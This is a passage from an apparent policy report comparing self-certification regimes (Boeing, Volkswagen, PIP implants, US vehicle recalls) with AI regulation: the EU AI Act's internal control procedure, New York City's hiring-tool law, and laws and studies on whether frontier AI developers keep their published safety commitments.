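Boeing has since regained one of the powers it lost, the power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) announced that the two had produced "comparable" findings on production quality over eight months, and let Boeing issue all the certificates from 20 July 2026.

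Taking turns is a sensible way to compare a company's checks with a regulator's, and few regulators have tried it. But Boeing knew about the comparison, so its staff may have been more careful than usual. The FAA's announcement also contains no figures, and similar findings do not prove that either side found every fault. When a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX mid-flight in January 2024, government inspectors had been responsible for all final approvals of the model for more than four years (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

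Restoring this power is also weak evidence about the failure that caused the crashes. Airways points out that the 2026 decision covers individual aircraft, not approval of the design. The MCAS hazard was in the design, so an inspector who checked that each MAX matched its approved plans would have passed every one. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 are still listed as open, including one on how the FAA should assess new technology in old aircraft models.

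### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The FAA misunderstood a system that Boeing had at least named. Volkswagen hid the relevant software altogether, in cars that regulators could easily test.

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the model meets emission limits. The manufacturer runs most of the tests and submits the results, and the EPA repeats some of them in its own laboratory. In the test, the car drives on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The cars ran their emission controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road.

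The test results Volkswagen submitted were therefore genuine, but it falsely declared that the cars had no "defeat device", the legal term for equipment that weakens emission controls in normal driving. Repeating the official test would not have exposed this, even at an honest and independent laboratory, because the software would have detected the test every time.

Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy while testing diesel cars on American roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. The group expected American models to be cleaner than European ones and did not particularly suspect Volkswagen. The engineers drove the cars around California with portable measuring equipment in the boot. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and a Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit.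 Both cars had passed in the laboratory. A BMW tested in the same way mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that diesel emission controls could work on the road.

The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that did not fix them. It admitted the deception only in September 2015, after the EPA and California's air regulator had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. The threat was credible because the regulators only had to withhold approval to carry it out.

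The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. By 2020, fines, compensation and repairs had cost the company more than 30 billion euros. The EPA told manufacturers in 2015 that it would add tests they could not predict. The EU introduced on-road emissions tests for new models in 2017. Since 2020, the European Commission has been able to test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to 30,000 euros per vehicle.

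On-road tests are much harder to recognise than a fixed sequence on rollers, but they still have published limits on conditions such as temperature and altitude. A manufacturer can tune its cars to do well within those limits and worse outside them. Regulators can reduce this problem by varying the test, but honest manufacturers also need a clear enough requirement to design for.

### PIP breast implants

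The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) legally needed approval from a notified body, as well as its own declaration, to sell breast implants in the EU. It hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, which approved its design documents and inspected its quality system from the late 1990s.

For years, PIP filled most of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone of its own instead of the medical-grade gel in the approved design. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the unapproved gel from the inspectors. The inspectors saw paperwork for a quality system that looked sound, and did not test the implants.

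Surgeons noticed the problem first, because the implants ruptured unusually often. The French medical products regulator inspected the factory in March 2010, found the industrial silicone and took the implants off the market. By then an estimated 300,000 women worldwide had them. A British government review concluded in 2012 that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as others, though it found no evidence of long-term harm from the gel. Many women had them removed. PIP went bankrupt, so victims could recover little from it. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

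Victims also sued TÜV Rheinland, which argued that PIP had deceived it too and that its job was to assess PIP's quality system, not to look for fraud. The case of one German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In 2017 the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left liability to national law.

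German and French courts then ruled differently on TÜV Rheinland's liability. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017 because the company had had no cause for suspicion. In France, the highest civil court overturned a decision in TÜV Rheinland's favour in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021.

The 2017 ruling exposed a weakness in the law. A notified body had to investigate once it had evidence of a problem, but it was unlikely to find such evidence if it announced its visits and never opened an implant. PIP's purchase records could have helped, since a factory that buys too little approved gel for the number of implants it sells must be filling some of them with something else.

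EU legislators have since closed much of this gap. The Medical Devices Regulation, which took effect in 2021, requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. But manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body, the arrangement that made Gujarat's pollution auditors unreliable.

### US vehicle safety

Since the late 1960s, US federal law has required each manufacturer to certify that its vehicles meet all applicable safety standards, such as those on brakes, seat belts and crash protection. The manufacturer states this on a label fixed to the car. Neither the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) nor any other outside body has to approve the design before sale. In Europe, by contrast, a public authority must approve each type of car before the manufacturer can sell it.

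The system relies on checks after sale:

1. NHTSA buys new cars from dealers and has laboratories test them against the standards. A manufacturer cannot easily prepare a special car for the test, as it could if it supplied the sample.
2. A manufacturer that learns of a safety defect or a breach of a standard must tell NHTSA within five working days.
3. It must then recall the vehicles and repair them free of charge. NHTSA can order a recall if it refuses.
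4. NHTSA can fine companies that delay or conceal a defect, and the authorities can prosecute in serious cases.

In recent years there have been about 1,000 recalls a year, covering roughly 30 to 40 million vehicles and pieces of equipment. Manufacturers start most of them, though sometimes only after NHTSA has begun asking questions. These figures don't measure the rate of non-compliance, because many recalls concern defects that no standard covers, one recall may involve a few dozen cars or several million, and a rise may mean worse cars or more honest manufacturers. But they do show that companies regularly admit that products they certified were faulty, which European sellers of cheap electronics seldom do.

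A recall also works as a penalty that grows with sales. If a repair costs $100 per car, a fault in 10,000 cars costs $1 million, and the same fault in 2 million cars costs $200 million. The manufacturer pays whether it was dishonest or unlucky, so it has a reason to look for honest errors before it starts production.

Road deaths per mile driven in the United States have fallen by more than three-quarters since 1966. Better roads, less drunk driving and faster medical care account for part of this, but NHTSA researchers estimated that vehicle safety technology saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts and airbags could not have saved so many people if manufacturers had often certified cars in which they did not work. This does not prove that self-certification is better than prior approval. Several European countries have lower death rates than the United States, but they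 differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show which system is better.

Critics say that NHTSA finds defects too slowly and depends too much on what companies tell it. General Motors employees knew for about a decade of problems with an ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. The company recalled the first cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA had received complaints and crash reports but missed the pattern, and the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised it for this in 2015. NHTSA fined General Motors $35 million, which was then the legal maximum but trivial for a company of that size. Congress later tripled the limit.

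The airbag supplier Takata deceived car manufacturers with false test data. Its airbags could explode and spray metal fragments, and the resulting recall, the largest in American history, covered about 67 million airbags. The manufacturers had trusted Takata when they issued the certifications that buyers relied on.

Car makers also design for known tests, though usually within the law. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Only three of the first eleven luxury and near-luxury cars tested got one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers soon improved their results, but when the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that protected drivers well, only one earned a good rating. The institute could find this difference because it was free to create a new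 test.

### Why famous failures can mislead

Investigators studied the 737 MAX because it crashed. They rarely spend 18 months reading emails about a plane that flies safely, so nobody knows how many successful projects also had schedule pressure, worried engineers and a manufacturer that understated how new a feature was.

This makes it easy to blame whatever the failures have in common. In 2018, four American aircraft manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own planes. Delegation was so common that almost any American airliner would have involved it, whether or not it crashed. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while carrying billions of people under the same system. That record should count in delegation's favour, although it excludes the two MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign.

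Some failures also go unnoticed. Without an unusual number of ruptures, PIP might have sold industrial silicone for another decade, and people would have cited it as a well-supervised company. The American car system may likewise look better than it is, because a defect that causes a few scattered crashes is easy to mistake for bad driving. Case histories can therefore show how a check failed without establishing how often such checks fail.

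### What separates the working example from the failures

The cases do not divide according to whether an outsider approved the product in advance. A more useful comparison is between what the outside checkers examined and where the fault was:

| Case | What outsiders mainly examined | Where the fault was |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Documents, many of them approved by Boeing's own staff | A design hazard that the documents understated |
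| Volkswagen | Emissions in a published laboratory test | Emissions on the road |
| PIP | A quality system, during announced visits | The gel inside the implants |
| US vehicle safety | Cars bought from dealers, plus complaints and crash reports | Sometimes in the car as tested, sometimes outside any standard |

US vehicle safety regulators examine the product that customers buy, and the company does not choose the sample. In the other cases, the company had a lot of influence over what the checker saw. The vehicle regulators have missed faults too, mainly when they depended on companies for information, as with the ignition switch, or when no standard covered the problem.

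Car makers have a lot to lose and expect to deal with NHTSA for decades, as Boeing and Volkswagen did with their regulators. But NHTSA also gives car makers a routine way to admit a fault. A recall is expensive and embarrassing, but car companies survive many of them, so admitting a problem is often cheaper than hiding it. Volkswagen's managers had no comparable option, because admitting that the software existed meant admitting to fraud.

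Finally, cars are well suited to a system that checks safety after sale. Millions are on the road, so a fault usually shows up in scattered incidents before it has harmed most of the people exposed to it. Mechanics can often repair each remaining car in an afternoon. By contrast, the first clear sign of the MCAS fault was a crash that killed 189 people, and removing a PIP implant required surgery.

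## High-risk AI systems assessed by their own providers

Under the EU's AI Act, most companies that sell high-risk AI systems will certify the systems themselves, without outside approval before sale, much as American car makers do with cars. No company has had to do this yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules until at least December 2027, so nobody can say how often companies' declarations under the Act are true. The available evidence is the text of the procedure, a small trial of self-certification, and the record of a New York City law that lets employers decide whether it applies to them.

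### The internal control procedure

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, justice and elections. AI can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift. In both cases the provider must meet requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

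Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. Under the internal control procedure in *Annex VI* to the Act, it makes three checks:

1. It verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing, data handling and so on) complies with the Act.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the software meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that its design and development process, and its monitoring of the software after sale, match the documentation.

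The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark (digitally, for software) and registers the system in an EU database. It must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. For software that keeps learning after sale, however, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*.

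The EU database makes these declarations easier to find than those for products such as kettles. *Annex VIII* of the EU AI Act requires each entry to include the system's purpose, a basic description of its inputs and logic, and a copy of the declaration. A rejected job applicant who knows which software the employer used could look it up, but would not find the technical documentation there. *Article 49* puts systems for law enforcement, migration and border control in a restricted section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see.

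None of the three checks requires a new test. The Act does require testing during development, against measures and thresholds that the provider sets in advance. Suppose the company decides that its software is accurate enough if the software agrees with experienced recruiters 80% of the time. A score of 82% would then pass, though a stricter company might have required 95%. An authority could object that 80% is too low, but the Act gives no figure to support the objection.

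*Annex VI* also does not require the people checking the software to be independent of those who build or sell it. Small companies may have nobody independent to ask, and Braithwaite wanted government inspectors to check such firms directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, instead reduces their paperwork. It lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for technical documentation and lets many of them simplify parts of their quality management.

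### Which systems need a notified body

Most providers of systems for listed uses must use internal control. A hiring-software company can pay for an outside audit, but the audit is not part of the legal procedure.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, including emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own "common specifications" |
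| All other listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking | The provider |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the law on that product prescribes |

Providers of biometric systems may need a notified body only temporarily. They must use one until harmonised standards cover all the requirements, after which a provider that follows those standards can choose internal control instead. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

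AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the law requires a third party to assess that product, but some product laws let a manufacturer skip this assessor, called a notified body, if it follows harmonised standards. The European Union's amendments confirm that manufacturers keep this option when they add AI, provided they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The amendments also move machinery to separate rules and exclude products that need third-party assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

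A provider that needs a notified body can normally choose which one to hire, as PIP chose TÜV Rheinland. The amendments make an exception for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or integrates into a very large online platform. If such a system needs third-party assessment, the Commission will assign the work to a notified body. This is closer to the Gujarat experiment, in which plants could not choose their auditors, but the provider still pays the notified body directly. The exception will cover few systems because the AI Office does not supervise AI in regulated products and most listed uses need no notified body.

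### Deciding that a listed system is not high-risk

A provider may be able to avoid the assessment altogether. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system for a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the provider judges this for itself. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which in hiring might work as follows:

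- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format.
- It improves the result of work a person has already done, such as tidying up a recruiter's interview notes.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews its findings. For example, it might flag a manager who gives unusually low scores.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by translating applications before a recruiter reads them.

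A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as performance at work, so software that ranks job applicants by their likely performance cannot use the exemption.

A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before sale, register the system and give the documentation to national authorities on request. The 2026 amendments kept these duties but shortened the register entry. The original list, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, would have required providers to publish a short summary of their grounds and name the member states where they offered the system, but the amendments removed both requirements. The entry still gives the provider, the system, its purpose and status, and the condition the provider relies on to claim the exemption.

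The European Union justifies the change as a way to reduce costs without weakening protection. But a trade union that finds a CV tool registered as "preparatory" will no longer see the provider's reasons for that classification. An authority can still ask for the full reasoning, but it will have less information for deciding which claims to question.

A wrong exemption does more damage than one careless check because it frees the system from all the high-risk requirements. Suppose companies sell 1,000 systems for listed uses, and 700 of them are high-risk. Providers correctly exempt the other 300 but also wrongly exempt 200 of the 700, so 200 of the 500 registered exemptions are false. Authorities need to sample the exemptions as well as the systems that providers declared high-risk. If they inspect only the 500 declared systems, they may find that all of them comply and miss the 200 high-risk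 systems that nobody assessed.

Providers have also had to wait for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission issued draft guidelines in May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the draft does not let a provider avoid high-risk classification through a disclaimer or a narrow description if customers will realistically use the system for high-risk purposes.

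A provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but only if an authority notices. Providers must register an exemption only for systems with uses listed as high-risk, so a company that decides its product has no listed use, or is not AI at all, creates no entry that anyone could question.

### New dates and unfinished standards

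The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The amendments moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The European Union attributes the delay mainly to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

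Many systems may go unassessed for longer, because a system already on the market when the rules start needs no assessment until its design changes significantly. If the hiring-software company lawfully sells a single copy in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without an assessment. This gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline, although software that needs regular major updates will not stay exempt for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

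The standards are still incomplete. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the official citation of the first, EN 18286:2026. This standard covers quality management, so following it creates a presumption that the company's procedures comply, but not that the AI system does.

Until standards cover matters such as accuracy and data, providers have to interpret the Act's general wording. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to help them. The people who write the standards strongly influence how much assurance a true declaration of conformity provides. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how the standards writers work.

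### A trial with an emotion recognition system

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried to certify a system of their own. They started from the software behind RIOT, an art installation with a film that changes in response to the viewer's facial expression, captured by a webcam. Its developers no longer maintained the software, so the researchers rebuilt it, then assessed and improved their version.

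Because there were no EU standards, the researchers used a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It works like a long questionnaire covering fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They had time to assess only reliability and fairness.

The rebuilt software had to classify faces as angry, afraid, calm or surprised. It was right 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The software gives each emotion a probability, and further tests showed that the probability of its top choice, called its "confidence", averaged only 27%. It was therefore rating all four emotions as almost equally likely, which the accuracy figure did not reveal. The training images also had no labels for race, sex or age, so nobody could check whether the software worked equally well for different groups.

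The researchers enlarged the model from about 1,700 adjustable parameters to more than 300,000. They added a third set of images, labelled all of them by race, sex and age group, and simulated poor lighting and head coverings. Then they repeated the assessment:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not measured | 70% and 66% |
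| Accuracy for Caucasian, Asian and African-American faces | Not measured | Nearly 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not measured | 46% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the new version met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. The process led them to find and fix problems that a quick look at the accuracy figure would have missed. This is encouraging for supporters of self-certification, who hope that having to document a system will lead companies to improve it. However, the 14-point rise in accuracy is only a rough measure of the improvement, because the researchers tested the two versions on different sets of images.

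The trial also shows how much discretion an assessor has in deciding what counts as a pass. Accuracy for people over 70 was more than 22 points lower than for younger people. The researchers disclosed this gap but accepted it because they could not find more training images and elderly people were not the installation's main audience. They said other uses would require a fix before certification. They also judged a gap of almost eight points between racial groups "acceptable" without citing an external limit. A company with a launch date would have had stronger reasons to be lenient.

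The first version's confidence scores were lower than its accuracy, while the second version's are about ten points too high. The rise in confidence from 27% to 79% may therefore not be the gain in reliability that the researchers took it to be. An operator who relies on the scores might now trust the software too much. An outside assessor could have questioned the researchers' interpretation, but only by checking more than whether confidence had risen.

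The exercise fell well short of what the Act demands:

- The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so satisfying it creates no presumption of conformity.
- Completing it does not replace the legal assessment procedure or the declaration of conformity.
- The provider would also need a quality management system, complete technical documentation and monitoring after sale.
- It would have to check that the use is legal at all, since the Act has banned most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025.

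Emotion recognition counts as biometrics, so a commercial provider could not rely on internal control until harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the requirements. The trial covered one small system, which its own developers assessed without commercial pressure. It suggests what a conscientious provider can learn from self-certification, but it does not show how often ordinary providers would make true declarations.

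### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has enforced *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) since July 2023. The law applies to employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum acceptable ratio.

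Employers decide whether they need an audit under this law, although they do not certify their own tools. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules limit this phrase to cases where an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors. An employer that treats a tool's score as one of several equal factors can conclude that the law does not apply. Unlike a provider that claims the EU exemption, it does not have to register this conclusion.

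Soon after enforcement began, researchers from Cornell University and partner organisations had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that the researchers attributed the low numbers partly to employers' wide discretion to decide whether the law covers them.

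A missing notice does not prove a violation, so the study does not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer without a notice may not use an automated tool, may use one the law does not cover, or may have posted the notice somewhere the students did not look. Assuming all 18 audits were valid, the compliance rate would be 23% if 20% of the 391 employers (78) used covered tools, but about 90% if only 5% (about 20) did. The study could not establish the actual rate because nobody outside the companies knew how many used covered tools.

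DLA Piper reports that the New York State Comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

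Fewer than 17 employers may have broken the law, since some of the 17 problems may prove groundless and one audit may contain several. Even so, the department missed a lot. It had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. These employers had at least published something. An employer that wrongly decided the law did not apply, and posted nothing, was even less likely to come to the department's attention.

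Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year. Fines that large should persuade most employers to pay for an audit, but only if they expect the city to catch them for skipping it. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

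### Arguments over internal control

Providers argue that they know their own products best, as the EU argued of manufacturers in 2008. An outsider would need weeks to learn how a hiring tool works, and companies change software far more often than household appliances. If a provider had to wait for a notified body to assess every substantial modification, it might be slower to correct a bias it had discovered.

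Another objection to verification is its cost. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that verification would cost providers 3,000 to 7,500 euros for a typical high-risk system worth about 170,000 euros. An established company can afford that, but it could matter to a start-up with several products.

Qualified assessors are also scarce. The Act's preamble recommends limiting third-party assessment at first, because existing certifiers are experienced mainly in product safety and the high-risk uses listed in the Act pose other kinds of risk. A notified body that has spent decades testing lifts may know little about discrimination in credit scoring. If the EU required outside assessment before enough competent bodies existed, providers might face long queues or get superficial approvals.

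Critics reply that the person who bears the risk is often not the customer. An employer chooses the hiring tool, but a rejected applicant suffers if it is biased. On this view, a 7,500-euro assessment is cheap if the software scores 100,000 applicants, at 7.5 cents each. Critics also doubt that a provider's knowledge of its system makes it a fair judge. The emotion recognition trial gives them some support, because the researchers knew their system thoroughly and still passed it with a large gap in accuracy for older people.

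Checks after sale are one argument for internal control. The European Union's amendments let the AI Office enter company premises, demand access to the AI systems it supervises and fine providers that break the rules. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority. These powers are substantial, but someone has to suspect a problem before they are used. A rejected job applicant cannot tell whether the hiring software treated others better, so complaints will probably reveal less about hiring tools than crash reports do about cars.

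Outside assessment would not by itself solve the problems of self-assessment. New York already requires independent auditors, and the Comptroller still found problems in their published work. Employers hire those auditors, just as Gujarat's plants hired theirs before the experiment. Requiring every provider to use a notified body of its own choice could produce many certificates without improving the systems much.

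Article 43 of the Act lets the European Commission extend notified-body assessment to the other listed uses, taking into account how well internal control works and whether enough qualified bodies exist. To judge internal control fairly, the Commission would need authorities to test a random sample of systems, including some that providers have declared exempt.

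## Whether frontier developers keep the safety commitments they publish

Frontier developers have published safety commitments since 2023, so they have a longer record than providers under the EU's high-risk rules, who do not yet have to sign anything. Researchers have mostly scored the text of these commitments, and evidence of how the companies acted comes mainly from release dates, changes to their frameworks and lawsuits.

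### What the companies promise and report

A safety framework consists mostly of promises. A company might promise to test each new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model above a set level until the company has added safeguards. A system card contains facts about one model, such as which tests the company ran and what the model scored. In a risk report, the company argues for a conclusion, for example that its models pose little risk of catastrophe with their current safeguards.

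Frameworks, system cards and risk reports can be unreliable in different ways. A company breaks its framework if it releases a model it promised to hold back, and its system card is false if it misstates a test score. But a risk report can cite only accurate test results and still reach the wrong conclusion about the future.

Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, starting with Anthropic in September 2023. The White House obtained public pledges from leading developers the same year, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Companies that ignored these pledges risked embarrassment but not fines.

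### Which commitments the law now backs

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that addresses ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). The law leaves the framework's content largely to the company. For example, a company must describe its approach to outside assessment but does not have to commission any.

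When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which can be part of a system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state may therefore have to find out what a company knew when it made a false statement. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

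Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, giving the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. According to a later legislative analysis, amendments added the good-faith exception and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53 but is stricter in places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. Companies have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and they need the state's agreement to depart from quarterly risk summaries. They also pay for the Department of Financial Services office that oversees them. From 1 January 2027, the penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*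 (2026), allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York is still building the capacity to enforce this law. Spangler (2026) reported the state AI oversight office's first full-time hire in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The state's Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

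The EU gives companies less freedom to set their own standard. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice drafted by independent experts explains how to meet these requirements. Providers can show compliance by signing the code, which requires them to give the Commission's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Most leading American developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way.

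The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and recommend changes. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or supplies misleading information.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties possible from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
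| Who writes the standard | The company, on topics set by law | The company, on topics set by law, in detail | The company, following the Act and, if it signs, the code's criteria |
| Who checks | The Attorney General investigates; the Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services reviews incident reports; the Attorney General sues | The AI Office |
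| Maximum penalty for a false statement or breach | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, while a single $1 million fine in California would cost it less than half an hour's revenue. If keeping a promise meant delaying a release by a week, at a cost of $50 million, the developer would save money by breaking it even if the state were certain to find out. Breaking the promise might no longer save money if a court counted many violations or if customers left, but SB 53 does not define how to count violations.

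The American laws resemble Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, but SB 53 leaves out two of its checks. SB 53 does not require an official to approve a framework before it takes effect. It also does not require employees to report breaches to the state, as Braithwaite's compliance directors would have to, though it protects staff who work on serious risks if they choose to report a breach.

People disagree about how much checking SB 53 provides. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an approach that trusts companies to design and disclose their safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. But the advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney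 General's suspicions. The text of the law supports this objection, since it requires no routine inspections or audits. Ziosi also accepts that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

### Public evidence on the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether companies kept their early promises. It covers sixteen companies that had made eight commitments, including to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks and protect model weights.

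The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched documents each company had published by the end of 2024. For each question, they gave the company one point if they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, or four points. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74.4%, which implies an average of about 40% for the other ten companies. The Forum's members had signed earlier than most of the others. Their higher scores may reflect a more serious approach to safety, but they are also large companies that publish a great deal, and several of the lower scorers mainly use or sell other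 companies' models.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must therefore have earned eight of the fifteen points available to them.

These scores measure public evidence that companies kept their promises, not whether they kept them. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish proof. A company that stores its weights on isolated machines and watches everyone with access would still score zero if it published nothing about this for fear of helping thieves. Another company could score full marks for a detailed security policy that it fails to follow, because the researchers did not use leaks, press reports or outside analyses.

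The share of promises that companies kept could therefore be higher or lower than the 53% average. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show success, and that companies publish a progress report, for instance after six months. They also want these reports to clarify what companies did differently because of their promises. A company that was already paying outsiders to find security flaws, for example, would earn points for something it would have done anyway.

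### How much the frameworks commit companies to

A company that promises little in its safety framework can keep every promise and still do little about safety. Stelling and colleagues, mostly at the nonprofit SaferAI, therefore scored the content of twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, largely adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria included whether a company defined how much risk it would accept, specified safeguards in advance and had its decisions audited.

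Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. But different companies did well on different criteria. If one company adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on each criterion, it would score 54%, three times the median:

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice from every company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 20% | 75% |
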